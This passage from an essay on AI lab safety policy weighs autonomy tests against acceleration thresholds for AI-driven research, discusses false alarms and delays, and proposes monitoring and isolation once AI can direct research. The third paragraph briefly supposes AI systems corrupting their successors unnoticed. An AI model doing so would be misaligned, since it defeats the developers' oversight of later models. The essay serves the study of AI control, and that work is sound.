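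Autonomy is also hard to define. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a research scientist "superhuman", even though AI already surpasses people at some narrow tasks. The post adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. A company with a commercial reason to continue would therefore decide for itself whether its model had met an unclear condition. Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.6 suggests that even a more modest test of replacement depends heavily on judgment.

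A threshold for acceleration can also be triggered late. If a company has to observe five times the 2024 pace for four months before it can be sure, it will have made 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace by then. Anthropic's 2024 wording reduced this delay by counting projected as well as observed progress, but a projection is easier to dispute. A threshold for autonomy would give an earlier warning in the slow laboratory, where the pace could jump as soon as someone shortened the review.

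AI progress can accelerate past a policy's threshold while people still direct the research. Whether this is a false alarm depends on the danger in question. If the concern is that AI systems might corrupt their successors unnoticed, a tripling of the rate of progress is weak evidence of danger in a laboratory whose researchers understand and check the work. Strict isolation might then be a heavy burden and add little safety. But the alarm is warranted if the concern is that governments and other institutions can't keep up.

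Another kind of false alarm could occur if people discovered a better training method and progress doubled with little help from AI. Society would have less time to prepare, but restricting AI systems that do research wouldn't address the cause. A company that looked only at speed could raise this false alarm, but if it insisted on proof that AI was responsible, it could spend months arguing while progress continued.

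I think developers should keep both tests and attach different precautions to each. Faster progress is a reason to report sooner, prepare defences and consider limiting the pace, whoever directs the research. AI that can do the research without people is a reason for stronger monitoring and isolation, even if progress is slow. The laboratory whose progress tripled would need the first set of precautions now. It would need the second once its AI systems could choose research directions as well as its staff can, or earlier if its staff could no longer follow the work they were directing.
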